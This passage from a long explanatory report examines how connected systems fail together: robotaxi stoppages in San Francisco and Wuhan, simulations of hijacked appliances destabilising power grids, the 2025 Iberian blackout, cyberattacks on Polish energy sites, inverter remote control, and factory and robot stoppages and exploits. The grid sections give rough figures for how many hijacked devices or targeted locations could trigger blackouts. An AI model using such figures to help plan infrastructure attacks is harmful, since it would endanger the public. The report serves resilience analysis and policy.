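San Francisco was far from this point. If a third of the city's roughly 1,400 kilometres of streets were in the blackout area, with one lane in each direction, the area had over 900 kilometres of lanes. Even if all 829 Waymo cars had stopped there at once, there would have been fewer than one per kilometre of lane. The model also assumes that cars stop at the same moment and stay there, but the Waymo cars didn't all stop at once, and most soon drove on.

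Yet the stopped cars held up an ambulance and firefighters, partly because they weren't in random places. Dark traffic signals made them stop at junctions, where one car can obstruct two streets. Vivek and colleagues left junctions out of their model and estimated that the omission would affect only about one junction in Manhattan. That estimate assumed 15 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, a density at which a two-lane kilometre is almost certainly blocked already. With six stopped cars per kilometre per lane, the same calculation gives about 70 of Manhattan's roughly 10,000 junctions. That is still less than 1%, but the calculation also assumes that cars stop at random positions, so it is a poor guide to a blackout.

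The Wuhan stoppage fits the model's assumptions better, since the cars stopped at about the same time and couldn't continue, but there were far too few of them to block the city. If 100 cars had been on one 50-kilometre ring road with three lanes in each direction, there would have been one for every three kilometres of lane. The formula gives almost no chance of a complete blockage at that density. The harm came from stranded passengers and reported collisions, which the model doesn't cover.

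Vivek and colleagues recognised that a few stopped cars can make traffic build up gradually, long before they block whole streets. This probably happened in San Francisco, where the dark traffic signals also slowed human drivers. The threshold of 13 is therefore the point at which a city is cut into disconnected parts, and emergency services can have serious difficulty well below it.

A stoppage of privately owned cars could come closer to the threshold. Each of the four largest manufacturers made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State, and Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling all of one manufacturer's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of disrupting all of Manhattan. But every car from that manufacturer would have to stop, including older ones with no network connection. Some connected cars might also keep driving, as many of the Jeeps with the faulty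 2025 update may have done. Vivek and colleagues also estimated that dividing vehicles among 20 separate networks would reduce the chance of citywide disruption from a single attack to less than 10%.

### What should a car do without help?

Engineers call the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip a "minimal risk condition." Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach this state, typically by pulling off the road, if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. In Wuhan, many cars stopped in traffic lanes instead. Stopping in a lane is simple and keeps the car from hitting anything, but on a fast road it can endanger the passengers.

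Smith has long argued that the industry's definition should set a minimum standard for this condition. A system that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which must handle such situations itself.

China is preparing a mandatory standard that covers this problem. According to the ifeng commentary, a draft submitted for approval in June 2026 requires a driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than simply leave the problem to remote staff. The industry ministry had published an earlier draft in February, so the Wuhan stoppage didn't prompt the standard, although it may have influenced the final wording. Much of the standard's effect depends on whether regulators would accept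 stopping in a traffic lane as "reasonable".

California's new rules focus on reporting and contact with emergency services. Since July 2026, operators have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Local officials can also send electronic orders to clear an area of driverless cars, as the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV can now reduce an operator's fleet, area or hours, whereas previously its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke the whole permit.

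Operators must also report each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and then needs retrieval or a human driver, at the scene or remote. A car that waits for advice and then continues by itself doesn't count. Under this rule, Waymo would have had to report at most about 63 of the 1,593 stops during the blackout. The Public Utilities Commission separately collects data on stops of two minutes or more. Waymo normally claims confidentiality for its figures, but it voluntarily released those for the blackout.

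The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Markey has asked the national road-safety regulator to investigate, and that two academic experts, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, want operators to obtain additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman says regulators should now require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

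Fleets are growing quickly while these rules take shape. At February's ratio, the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 agents on duty at any time. Waymo will probably employ fewer, because it expects its cars to handle more situations without human help. A smaller team would be enough on ordinary days but would have little spare capacity if every car in a city needed help at once.

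Smith points out that a blackout could cut the mobile network, and an earthquake could do the same. The cars would then have to cross San Francisco's junctions without working traffic lights or remote assistance, and adding remote agents would not help.

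## Could connected appliances, chargers and solar inverters black out a power grid?

Connected devices can disturb a power grid by switching on or off together, because supply and demand have to match at every moment. Simulations have produced conflicting results on whether hijacked appliances could cause a complete blackout, and no public report describes an attacker trying it. But solar inverters and data centres have reacted together to ordinary faults, and similar reactions from power plants contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

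### How a grid stays in balance

The current in a power grid repeatedly reverses direction. The number of complete cycles per second is the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Large generators on the same grid turn in step with one another. If demand exceeds supply, they make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. Operators can therefore use the frequency to tell whether supply and demand are balanced across the whole grid, even one that spans a continent.

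The more energy the rotating machines store, the more slowly the frequency changes. At first it falls at a rate of

f × ΔP / (2E),

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and E is the stored energy. Suppose a grid the size of continental Europe's loses 3 gigawatts (GW) while its machines store 1,500 gigawatt-seconds, enough to supply 300 GW for five seconds. The frequency begins to fall at 50 × 3 / 3,000 = 0.05 Hz per second. On an island grid that stores only 100 gigawatt-seconds, the same loss would lower it by 0.75 Hz per second.

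Reserves then stop the fall in frequency. In continental Europe, selected power stations and batteries raise their output automatically as the frequency drops, and must deliver their full reserve within 30 seconds. Slower reserves bring the frequency back to 50 Hz over the following minutes. If the frequency still falls to 49 Hz, relays start to disconnect blocks of customers, which engineers call automatic load shedding. This is meant to keep the generators running. Generators disconnect at extreme frequencies to avoid damage, and each disconnection makes the shortage worse.

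Continental Europe plans its fastest reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW, about the output of two very large nuclear reactors. A sudden 3 GW rise in demand has much the same effect on frequency. Switching on 1.5 million appliances of 2 kilowatts (kW) at once would cause a rise of that size, as would switching on about 270,000 car chargers of 11 kW.

An attacker would need to control more devices than that, since a heater that is already on can't be switched on again, and a charger draws power only if a car needs charging. If one charger in ten had a car ready to charge, the attacker would need 2.7 million chargers. If the same 3 GW were spread over ten minutes, demand would rise by only 5 megawatts (MW) a second, which operators could follow much more easily.

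The largest known botnets are poorly suited to causing a blackout because their devices draw little power. A television box draws perhaps 10 watts, so switching all 10 million devices in BadBox 2.0 on or off at once would change demand by about 100 MW, spread over many countries. A few hundred thousand hijacked chargers in one region would be far more dangerous.

### Three simulations of hijacked appliances

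In 2018 Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated sudden changes in demand from hijacked air conditioners and water heaters. They first used a simplified model of the western US grid with nine nodes and 315 MW of demand. When demand rose by about 30%, equivalent to switching on 90,000 air conditioners of 1 kW each, every generator disconnected within ten seconds.

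In their most alarming result, a 1% rise in demand, equivalent to switching on 210,000 air conditioners, started a cascade in a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak. The cascade disabled 263 power lines and cut off 86% of demand. In a model of the 2004 Polish grid, the same percentage rise disabled one line and cut off nobody. Lines in the 2004 model had more spare capacity, which may explain the difference.

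Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the experiment with more of the grid's protections included. Soltan's team had left out automatic load shedding and assumed that overloaded lines disconnect immediately. Huang's team added load shedding and a realistic delay before overloaded lines disconnect. On the same nine-node grid, a 15% rise in demand made every generator disconnect without load shedding. With load shedding, the relays cut 15% of demand and all the generators stayed on.

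Huang and colleagues then modelled a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 GW of demand. A 1% rise in demand lowered the frequency from 60 Hz to about 59.9 Hz and triggered no protections. A 10% rise, which would take more than eight million air conditioners, led to load shedding but no cascade. Even a 30% rise didn't cause a blackout, although the relays cut up to a quarter of demand in the worst-affected areas and parts of the grid began to run at different frequencies.

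Huang and colleagues doubted the Polish result because grid operators normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. Texas, for example, held at least 2,700 MW in reserve, nearly 4% of its peak demand, in case two reactors failed together. They concluded that the Polish grid, as modelled, did not meet the rule. Soltan's team had anticipated this objection, arguing that extra demand in thousands of places loads the lines differently from the loss of one generator. That is true, but a 1% rise spread across a country should add only about 1% to the load on most lines.

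Some of Huang's assumptions make the grid look more resilient. The simulated relays disconnect a line only when its current exceeds twice the normal limit. In the 2003 Italian blackout, a line at about 110% of its rated capacity sagged into a tree, a failure this model would have missed. The simulations also cover only the first seconds of an attack. In one test, demand rose and then fell sharply, and the frequency settled at 61.7 Hz. The team noted that generators disconnect immediately only at 61.8 Hz, but under the paper's settings they also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 Hz. Operators would have had very little time to keep them connected.

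*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), which shares an author with the 2019 paper, examined what an attacker with better information could do. It used a model of the New England grid with 39 nodes, 6.1 GW of demand and a fuller set of protections. When the hijacked devices were spread evenly and switched on at random times, fewer than 4% of attacks caused a complete blackout, which supports Huang's conclusion. When the simulated attacker acted only in a few places where the voltage was already close to unstable, and only when conditions were favourable, up to about 90% of attacks caused one.

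The botnet in this scenario has 150,000 devices of 3 kW, or about 3,850 per node. In the team's main example, the attacker uses only the devices at three nodes, which together draw about 35 MW, less than 0.6% of the grid's demand. A grid that collapses after such a small change must already be very close to its limits. Huang's objection to the Polish result therefore seems to apply here too, even though Shekari's team modelled the protections in more detail.

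| Study | Grid model | Sudden change in demand | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan's team | 9 nodes | +30% | 90,000 air conditioners | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan's team | Poland, 2008 | +1% | 210,000 air conditioners | 86% of demand loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | Over 5,000 nodes | +1% | 822,000 air conditioners | No protections needed |
| Huang and colleagues | Over 5,000 nodes | +10% | 8.2 million air conditioners | Relays cut 5% of demand |
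| Huang and colleagues | Over 5,000 nodes | +30% | About 24 million air conditioners | Large load shedding, no blackout |
| Shekari and colleagues | 39 nodes | A few chosen places | Botnet of 150,000 devices of 3 kW | Complete blackout in up to about 90% of attacks |

No simulation has shown whether a targeted attack would work on a large real grid that follows the N-1 rule. Huang's team simulated such a grid but spread the hijacked devices evenly across it. Shekari's team targeted specific locations, but on a small test grid. The papers also don't show how many high-power devices an attacker could hijack in one area, or how closely in time they would respond to a command. The simulations assume that protective equipment is set correctly and works as set, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that misconfigured protection has started real blackouts.

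An attacker might also prolong a blackout that had another cause. Operators restart a grid in small, separate sections, which are easily disturbed. In the nine-node model, a sudden 10–20% rise in demand was enough to make the restart fail.

### Devices that react in unison

Devices can also switch together because they follow the same rule. Germany used to require small solar inverters to disconnect at once if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when solar panels were rare, but by 2011 the affected inverters could supply several times the 3 GW that Europe's reserves cover. On a sunny day, a small surplus of power could have raised the frequency to 50.2 Hz and made these inverters disconnect within a second, causing a shortage much larger than the reserves could cover.

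Such a frequency had occurred in November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 Hz. Germany changed the rule so that new inverters reduce their output gradually, and from 2012 it ordered changes to more than 300,000 existing installations. The risk had come from inverters working exactly as the rule required, without any hacker or software bug.

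In California, a measurement error had a similar effect. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused short circuits on high-voltage lines, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power. Much of the loss came from inverters that misread the brief voltage distortion as a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnected, although the actual frequency never fell below about 59.9 Hz. Because the inverters measured frequency in similar ways, the same error occurred simultaneously at solar farms far apart.

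Large consumers can also disconnect from the grid all at once. On 10 July 2024, a failed surge arrester on a power line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand then disconnected and moved to backup power. Many of the data centres had equipment that counted the dips and switched to backup after the third one in a minute. It didn't switch back automatically, so staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand.

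Each data centre in Virginia had acted sensibly by disconnecting to protect its own computers. The frequency rose by only about 0.05 Hz, because the data centres were connected to a very large grid, but the local voltage also rose and operators had to bring it down. The disconnected demand was half of Europe's 3 GW planning figure, and a future disconnection could be much larger because data centres are growing quickly.

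### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 Central European Summer Time, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Nearly 60 million people live there, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to carry out the official investigation. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel found no single cause and called the event the first of its kind in Europe because rising voltage drove the disconnections.

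Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it and lower the voltage.

Spain's grid did not absorb enough reactive power when it needed to. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, says that many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the operator had asked for. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

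Operators had also been dealing with oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Their countermeasures worked, but they raised the voltage by reducing the load on the lines. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little room before plants disconnected to protect themselves.

Output from large renewable plants fell by about 500 MW between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, pv magazine reports. At 12:32:57, another 355 MW disconnected in Granada. The grid lost 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW across five provinces over the next second or so. Each loss removed more absorption and pushed the voltage up further. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and within two seconds the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

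Automatic load shedding began, but it couldn't correct the excessive voltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. This is an important limit on Huang's reassuring results, which rely mainly on load shedding. The grid lost about 2.5 GW of generation, less than the 3 GW loss that continental Europe plans for, so a grid can have enough reserves to cover a loss and still collapse if the loss disturbs the voltage.

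Many plants disconnected too early. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the rules, and some plants reacted to voltage measured away from the point where they joined the grid. The similar settings were a shared weakness, and the rising voltage set off a cascade of disconnections.

Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, but nobody knows exactly how many. Modern Power Systems reports a loss of 208 MW of distributed generation and a further 317 MW rise in net demand, which disconnected rooftop solar might explain. The whole rise would equal the output of about 63,000 home systems producing 5 kW each. According to pv magazine, local grid companies had no actual production data for systems below 1 MW, and the panel relied partly on figures that two inverter manufacturers volunteered.

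The order of events is also uncertain. Some plant owners told the panel they had no fault records, and not all clocks were accurate enough to show which plant disconnected first, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026).

Investigations ruled out a cyberattack, according to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A*, but the companies involved still blame one another. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, says the blackout would not have happened if power stations had controlled the voltage as required. The power companies reply that the operator had scheduled too little voltage control and put it in the wrong places. Both criticisms could be partly right.

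The panel calculated that even much more stored rotational energy would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid, UKERC notes. This counts against the view of some commentators, who blamed the high share of solar power because solar panels add no rotating mass to the grid. Solar and wind plants can control voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had asked for a change and was waiting for approval. Spain revised the rule in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout, according to pv Europe.

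### Phones without power, and the restart

The blackout soon disrupted mobile networks. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025), an analysis of signal data from users' phones, found that the share of users in Portugal with no service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours and to more than a third that evening. Home internet had also failed, so people turned to mobile service just as the networks' backup batteries were running down. Operators switched off energy-intensive 5G equipment to make the batteries last longer.

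Whether customers kept service depended heavily on their operator's backup power. At the worst point, just over 16% of MEO's customers had no service, compared with nearly 30% at NOS, almost 70% at Vodafone and over 90% at DIGI. DIGI's customers lost service within four hours, and many had none for more than a day, well after electricity had returned. Kehoe suspects that central equipment failed as well as the masts. A connected alarm or medical monitor with its own battery could therefore have stayed online on one network but not on another in the same street.

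As in Italy in 2003, the telecommunications failure followed the blackout and did not cause it. Spain later drafted a decree that would require some telecommunications sites to have several hours of backup power. The Spanish regulator, CNMC (2026), supports the aim but wants the requirement introduced gradually, with cheaper options such as letting customers use a rival's network in an emergency.

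Engineers restarted the grid by bringing in power from France and Morocco and by starting hydroelectric plants that can run without outside electricity. Some early attempts failed, and certain lines disconnected repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, about 15.5 hours after it.

A small area of France had a brief disruption, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Lines at the border disconnected, which helped contain the cascade, and operators later helped end the blackout by switching lines back on. If the neighbouring grids had also collapsed, Spain and Portugal would have had to restart using their own plants.

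### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

Eight months later, on 29 December 2025, attackers disabled equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland during snow and low temperatures. The companies that run the local grids lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. But the farms kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity team. In the Viasat attack, German wind turbines also lost their remote connection and kept turning.

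CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time. Its findings don't support a Polish minister's statement, reported in The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*, that the country had come "very close to a blackout". ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) gives the affected capacity as about 1.2 GW, well below Europe's 3 GW planning figure. The Spanish case is a reason not to treat that figure as a guarantee, but the Polish investigators had studied the conditions on the day of the attack.

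The attack is still a warning because separate sites shared the same weaknesses. Many used the same models of control equipment with factory passwords, and CERT Polska says companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites. The attackers seem to have automated part of the destruction.

The same attackers targeted a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, where security software blocked their attempt to erase data. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. A steam turbine and a water-treatment system stopped, but staff restored them before anyone lost heating.

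The attackers reached the smaller plant through a private section of a mobile network that was supposed to be closed to outsiders. Any device in that section could contact any other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland and believes it is widely used abroad, so similar attacks may be possible elsewhere.

### Who can control the inverters?

The Polish attackers had to enter many sites, but a solar inverter manufacturer can often reach a whole fleet from one central control system. If 300,000 homes each have a 10 kW system from the same manufacturer, a single command or faulty update could remove 3 GW of generation from the grid on a very sunny day.

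Much of the current dispute is about China, whose companies dominate the market. In 2025 the European Solar Manufacturing Council, a trade group for their European competitors, estimated that Chinese-made inverters served more than 200 GW of solar capacity in Europe. Not all of them are online, and several companies supplied them, so nobody could switch off the full 200 GW with one command, but 3 GW is only 1.5% of that total.

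In May 2025, Reuters reported that American specialists had found undocumented communication equipment in some Chinese inverters. The report, based on unnamed sources, didn't say how many inverters had it or show that anybody had used it for an attack. There is clearer evidence that a manufacturer's software can disable inverters after they are installed. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States, where another company had exclusive rights to sell them. Deye attributed this to an automatic authorisation check.

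Supporters of restrictions argue that a government could order a manufacturer to misuse its legitimate access, and that better passwords would not prevent this. Opponents reply that a European or American manufacturer can also be hacked or send a bad update, and that replacing working inverters would be expensive. The Polish attack supports their point about hackers, because the damaged controllers included products from Hitachi and the Polish company Mikronika.

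A Lithuanian law that took effect in May 2025 bars Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations larger than 100 kW, but leaves the hardware in place. The threshold excludes ordinary rooftop systems, even though hundreds of thousands of them together can match the output of several power stations. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed broader powers to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including energy.

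## Can factories and industrial robots stop together?

Factories that share an owner or a supplier have stopped together several times, usually while their robots still worked. The plants stopped because they could not use the software that orders parts, or because managers had switched off a network they no longer trusted.

### How a factory is connected

An industrial robot depends on several layers of computers. The nearest is the robot controller, a cabinet that stores the robot's program and drives its motors. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs part of a production line, signals each robot when to start and synchronizes it with the conveyors and clamps. Above the PLCs, a manufacturing execution system tracks every product and selects the next one to build. The office network handles orders, stock and payments, and exchanges data with suppliers.

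Only the lowest layers can stop a robot directly. Failures higher up leave the robot in working order but idle, because no parts arrive or the line has no instructions for the next product. The times in this table are rough and vary between factories.

| What fails | Effect on the robots | Time until they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Robot controller | One robot stops | Immediate |
| PLC or safety circuit | All robots in that part of the line stop | Immediate |
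| Manufacturing execution system | Robots wait for the next job | Minutes to hours |
| Ordering system | Robots run out of parts | Hours to days |
| A supplier | Robots run out of one part | As long as the stock lasts |

One missing part can stop a whole production line, since a car can't usually leave the factory without its dashboard or brakes. If a carmaker has 1,000 direct suppliers and each has a serious failure once a century, the carmaker would face ten such failures a year. Most don't stop production, because the factory either has enough stock to last until the supplier recovers or can buy the part elsewhere.

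### Two stoppages at Toyota

On 26 February 2022, Kojima Industries, which makes plastic parts for Toyota, found an error on a file server. After restarting it, staff discovered a virus and a threatening message, according to Security Magazine's *Toyota halts production after cyberattack on supplier*. Toyota then announced it would suspend all 28 lines at 14 Japanese plants for both shifts on 1 March. A company that expects to run short of parts can schedule a stoppage like this, but broken robots would have stopped the lines without notice.

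The plants were due to restart the next morning, according to Toyota's *Resumption of Operations at Domestic Plants from March 2 (Wed.)* (2022). The expected loss was 13,000 cars, roughly one working day's output or 5% of a month's production in Japan.

The second stoppage, in August 2023, was an accident. During maintenance on 27 August, staff deleted and reorganised data on the servers that process parts orders. The disk ran out of space and the system stopped. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way, so Toyota couldn't switch to it. A second or third backup server is almost useless against a shared fault like this. Engineers moved the data to a larger server on 29 August, and the plants reopened the following day.

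A lack of disk space briefly stopped production at Toyota's Japanese plants. Those plants make about a third of Toyota's cars, according to a Reuters estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Toyota Shut Down 14 Factories Due to 'Insufficient Disk Space'*. Toyota built around 10 million of the world's 93 million or so vehicles in 2023, so the shutdown briefly stopped between 3% and 4% of world vehicle production.

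Toyota uses just-in-time production, in which a factory keeps only the parts it is about to use. Two days of extra stock might have kept the plants open both times. But Toyota lost about two working days to the stoppages in eighteen months, roughly half a percent of its production time, and holding large stocks could easily have cost more than the lost production. Keeping little stock can therefore be sensible for one company, even though it lets a supplier's failure stop the assembly line within hours.

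### Five weeks without production at Jaguar Land Rover

A much longer stoppage followed an attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in late August 2025. JLR (2025) announced the attack on 2 September and responded by shutting down all its systems worldwide. Manufacturing began to restart on 8 October and was back to normal by mid-November, according to JLR (2026).

There is no public evidence that the attackers damaged any robots. JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes the shutdown as a precaution. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that assesses the cost of cyber incidents, couldn't establish whether the attack had affected equipment on the factory floor. It thought the early October restart might mean any damage there was minor. The decision to shut down still suggested a serious risk that the attackers could reach the machines.

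Recovery took weeks partly because JLR had to make sure the attackers were gone. Ashish Shrestha, who led its security team at the time, said his staff took their time to prevent a second attack (Muncaster, 2026, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*). Toyota had a simpler task in 2023 because a full disk had caused its stoppage, so there was no attacker to remove.

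The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost Britain £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR's British factories made almost 5,000 fewer vehicles and lost £108 million for each week without production. The remaining losses came from the gradual recovery, repairing JLR's computer systems, and the effects on suppliers and dealers.

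That total may be too high. The centre made its estimate in October and assumed that production would recover steadily until early January, but JLR reached normal levels about seven weeks sooner. At £108 million a week, the faster recovery would reduce JLR's own modelled loss by about £400 million, not counting cars it built later to catch up. Suppliers would also have lost less. But the estimate excludes losses outside Britain. JLR recorded £260 million in direct costs from the attack over two quarters, excluding the profit it lost on unsold cars.

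Most of the affected organisations had not been hacked. JLR has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands more further down the chain, and they lost orders when its factories closed. Some cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a personally guaranteed loan. The damage spread through orders and payments, so better security at the suppliers would not have prevented it.

On 28 September the British government offered to guarantee a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion so that JLR could support its suppliers. The UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee* says the supply chain employs around 120,000 people. *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover* (Mahajan, 2025) reports that the loan didn't meet the export credit agency's normal criteria, so the business secretary formally instructed the agency to guarantee it.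 JLR hadn't drawn on the loan by the end of December. It had arranged other credit and set up its own £500 million scheme to pay suppliers earlier, so the guarantee may have mattered more as reassurance than as a source of cash.

British motor vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off monthly GDP, according to the Office for National Statistics. Restructuring at commercial vehicle plants caused part of the fall. Britain lost 5,000 vehicles a week, which was only about 0.3% of worldwide production.

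JLR also has plants in Slovakia, Brazil and India and a joint venture in China, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre describes a worldwide halt to its manufacturing. The stoppage was therefore long and international, but it was not a global-scale shutdown, because existing cars still worked and other manufacturers kept building new ones.

The attackers' motive is uncertain. In June 2026 the *New York Times* linked Russian hackers to the attack, and several security experts pointed out that nobody seemed to have demanded a ransom. Shrestha didn't confirm who was responsible, but he said the attackers had asked him not to involve the police. That request sounds more like extortion, although a government's hackers could imitate criminals to hide their identity. If the aim was sabotage, the attackers had no financial reason to let JLR recover.

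### When the machines themselves are infected

In August 2018, a virus directly stopped production machines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Staff had connected a new machine to the factory network without first removing the virus from it. The virus was a variant of WannaCry, which had hit computers around the world the year before, and it spread to machines at several plants. TSMC restored about 80% of the affected machines within two days. Isolation from the internet gave little protection because the virus arrived inside new equipment.

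In 2017 a team from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro also hijacked the controller of an ABB industrial robot arm in a laboratory. They could make the arm move slightly inaccurately while its screen showed nothing wrong. An attack like that might be worse than a stoppage, since a factory could ship thousands of faulty products before anybody noticed. ABB fixed the flaws the team had exploited.

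In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged and two humanoid robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without any human action, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real infections would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots.

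In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new way to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid, which costs about $20,000 and weighs around 40 kilograms. A hijacked G1 could spy on people, or walk into them with its collision detection off. Laflamme also showed that one G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in the same room (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Unitree has since closed a gap in its cloud service that the attack relied on, which protects every G1 from the attack as Laflamme described it. The remaining flaws are in the robots' firmware and will take longer to fix.

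An infection of this kind would have trouble leaving the building. The calculation for smart lamps in Paris gives a threshold of about 15,000 lamps with a range of 100 metres. If Bluetooth reaches 30 metres between robots indoors, the same formula gives

N = 4.5 × 105 / (π × 0.03²) ≈ 167,000.

Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Even if all of them were in Paris, they would be far too few to carry an infection across the city. A warehouse with dozens of robots could still lose all of them, and moving an infected robot could spread the infection to another site. No public report describes a confirmed attack in 2026 that spread between working robots, humanoid or industrial.

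Remote access has no such limit on distance. In 2025 Makris and Finisterre also found that Unitree's older Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the key could find and control connected Go1s anywhere. Unitree said hackers had obtained the key illegally, and it shut the service down.

### Could robots at many companies stop at once?

By most industry estimates, four companies have about half of the market for industrial robots: Japan's FANUC and Yaskawa; Germany's KUKA, which is owned by China's Midea; and ABB, which agreed in 2025 to sell its robot business to Japan's SoftBank. FANUC announced in 2023 that it had made its millionth robot. Even if all of those robots were still running, they would be a fifth of the 5 million in use in 2025, though FANUC has made more since.

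Chinese manufacturers are making the robot market more varied. They supplied 57% of the robots installed in China in 2024, up from about 28% a decade earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A fault in one foreign brand would therefore stop a smaller share of new robots in China, the largest market, than it would have ten years ago.

Robots from different brands can run the same software. ABB's IRC5 controller and KUKA's KR C4 both use VxWorks, an operating system for machines that must react at precise times. In 2019 the security company Armis announced eleven flaws in VxWorks. The flaws affected only some versions and configurations, so not every robot with VxWorks was vulnerable, but a flaw in shared software can affect more robots than a count of brands would suggest.

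Using several brands of robot inside one factory may even make factories more likely to stop together, because a production line that depends on every brand stops when any one of them fails. Suppose four manufacturers each supply a quarter of all robots, and a fault stops every robot made by one of them. The fault stops a quarter of the factories if each factory buys from only one manufacturer, but it stops all of them if every factory uses the four brands in sequence on the same production line.

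The strongest protection against a simultaneous failure is probably that factories replace robots and update software slowly. Industrial robots often work for ten years or more, so one brand's robots run many generations of software. Factory engineers usually test updates first and install them during planned breaks, because an hour of lost production is expensive. A faulty update would therefore take months to reach most robots, and the first factories affected could warn the rest. But security fixes arrive just as slowly, which leaves old flaws open to attackers.

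Remote maintenance could weaken this protection. Robot makers offer services that collect data from customers' machines and predict when a part will wear out. A connection that can only read data can't stop a robot, but one that can also change programs or install firmware is a control plane. If a manufacturer has such access to thousands of factories, a stolen account could affect them all on the same day.

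Failures in shared software and services could stop many factories at once more easily than failures in the robots themselves. Rival manufacturers with different robots may still use the same scheduling software, cloud servers and login service. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure both hit many companies at once through ordinary Windows computers. The JLR attack directly hit only one company, and JLR's suppliers still had orders from other customers. If the failure of a shared business system stopped several carmakers for five weeks, many suppliers would lose most of their customers at the same time, and some might close before production restarted.

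## What does artificial intelligence add to the risk?

No multi-country device failure has been publicly traced to a machine-learning model. The faulty CrowdStrike rule, the expired Chromecast certificate and the missing database address at Amazon were faults in ordinary software or its upkeep, and devices without AI were just as exposed to them. Companies don't always publish causes. Baidu, for example, had not explained the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage five months later, though that failure reportedly affected only that city.

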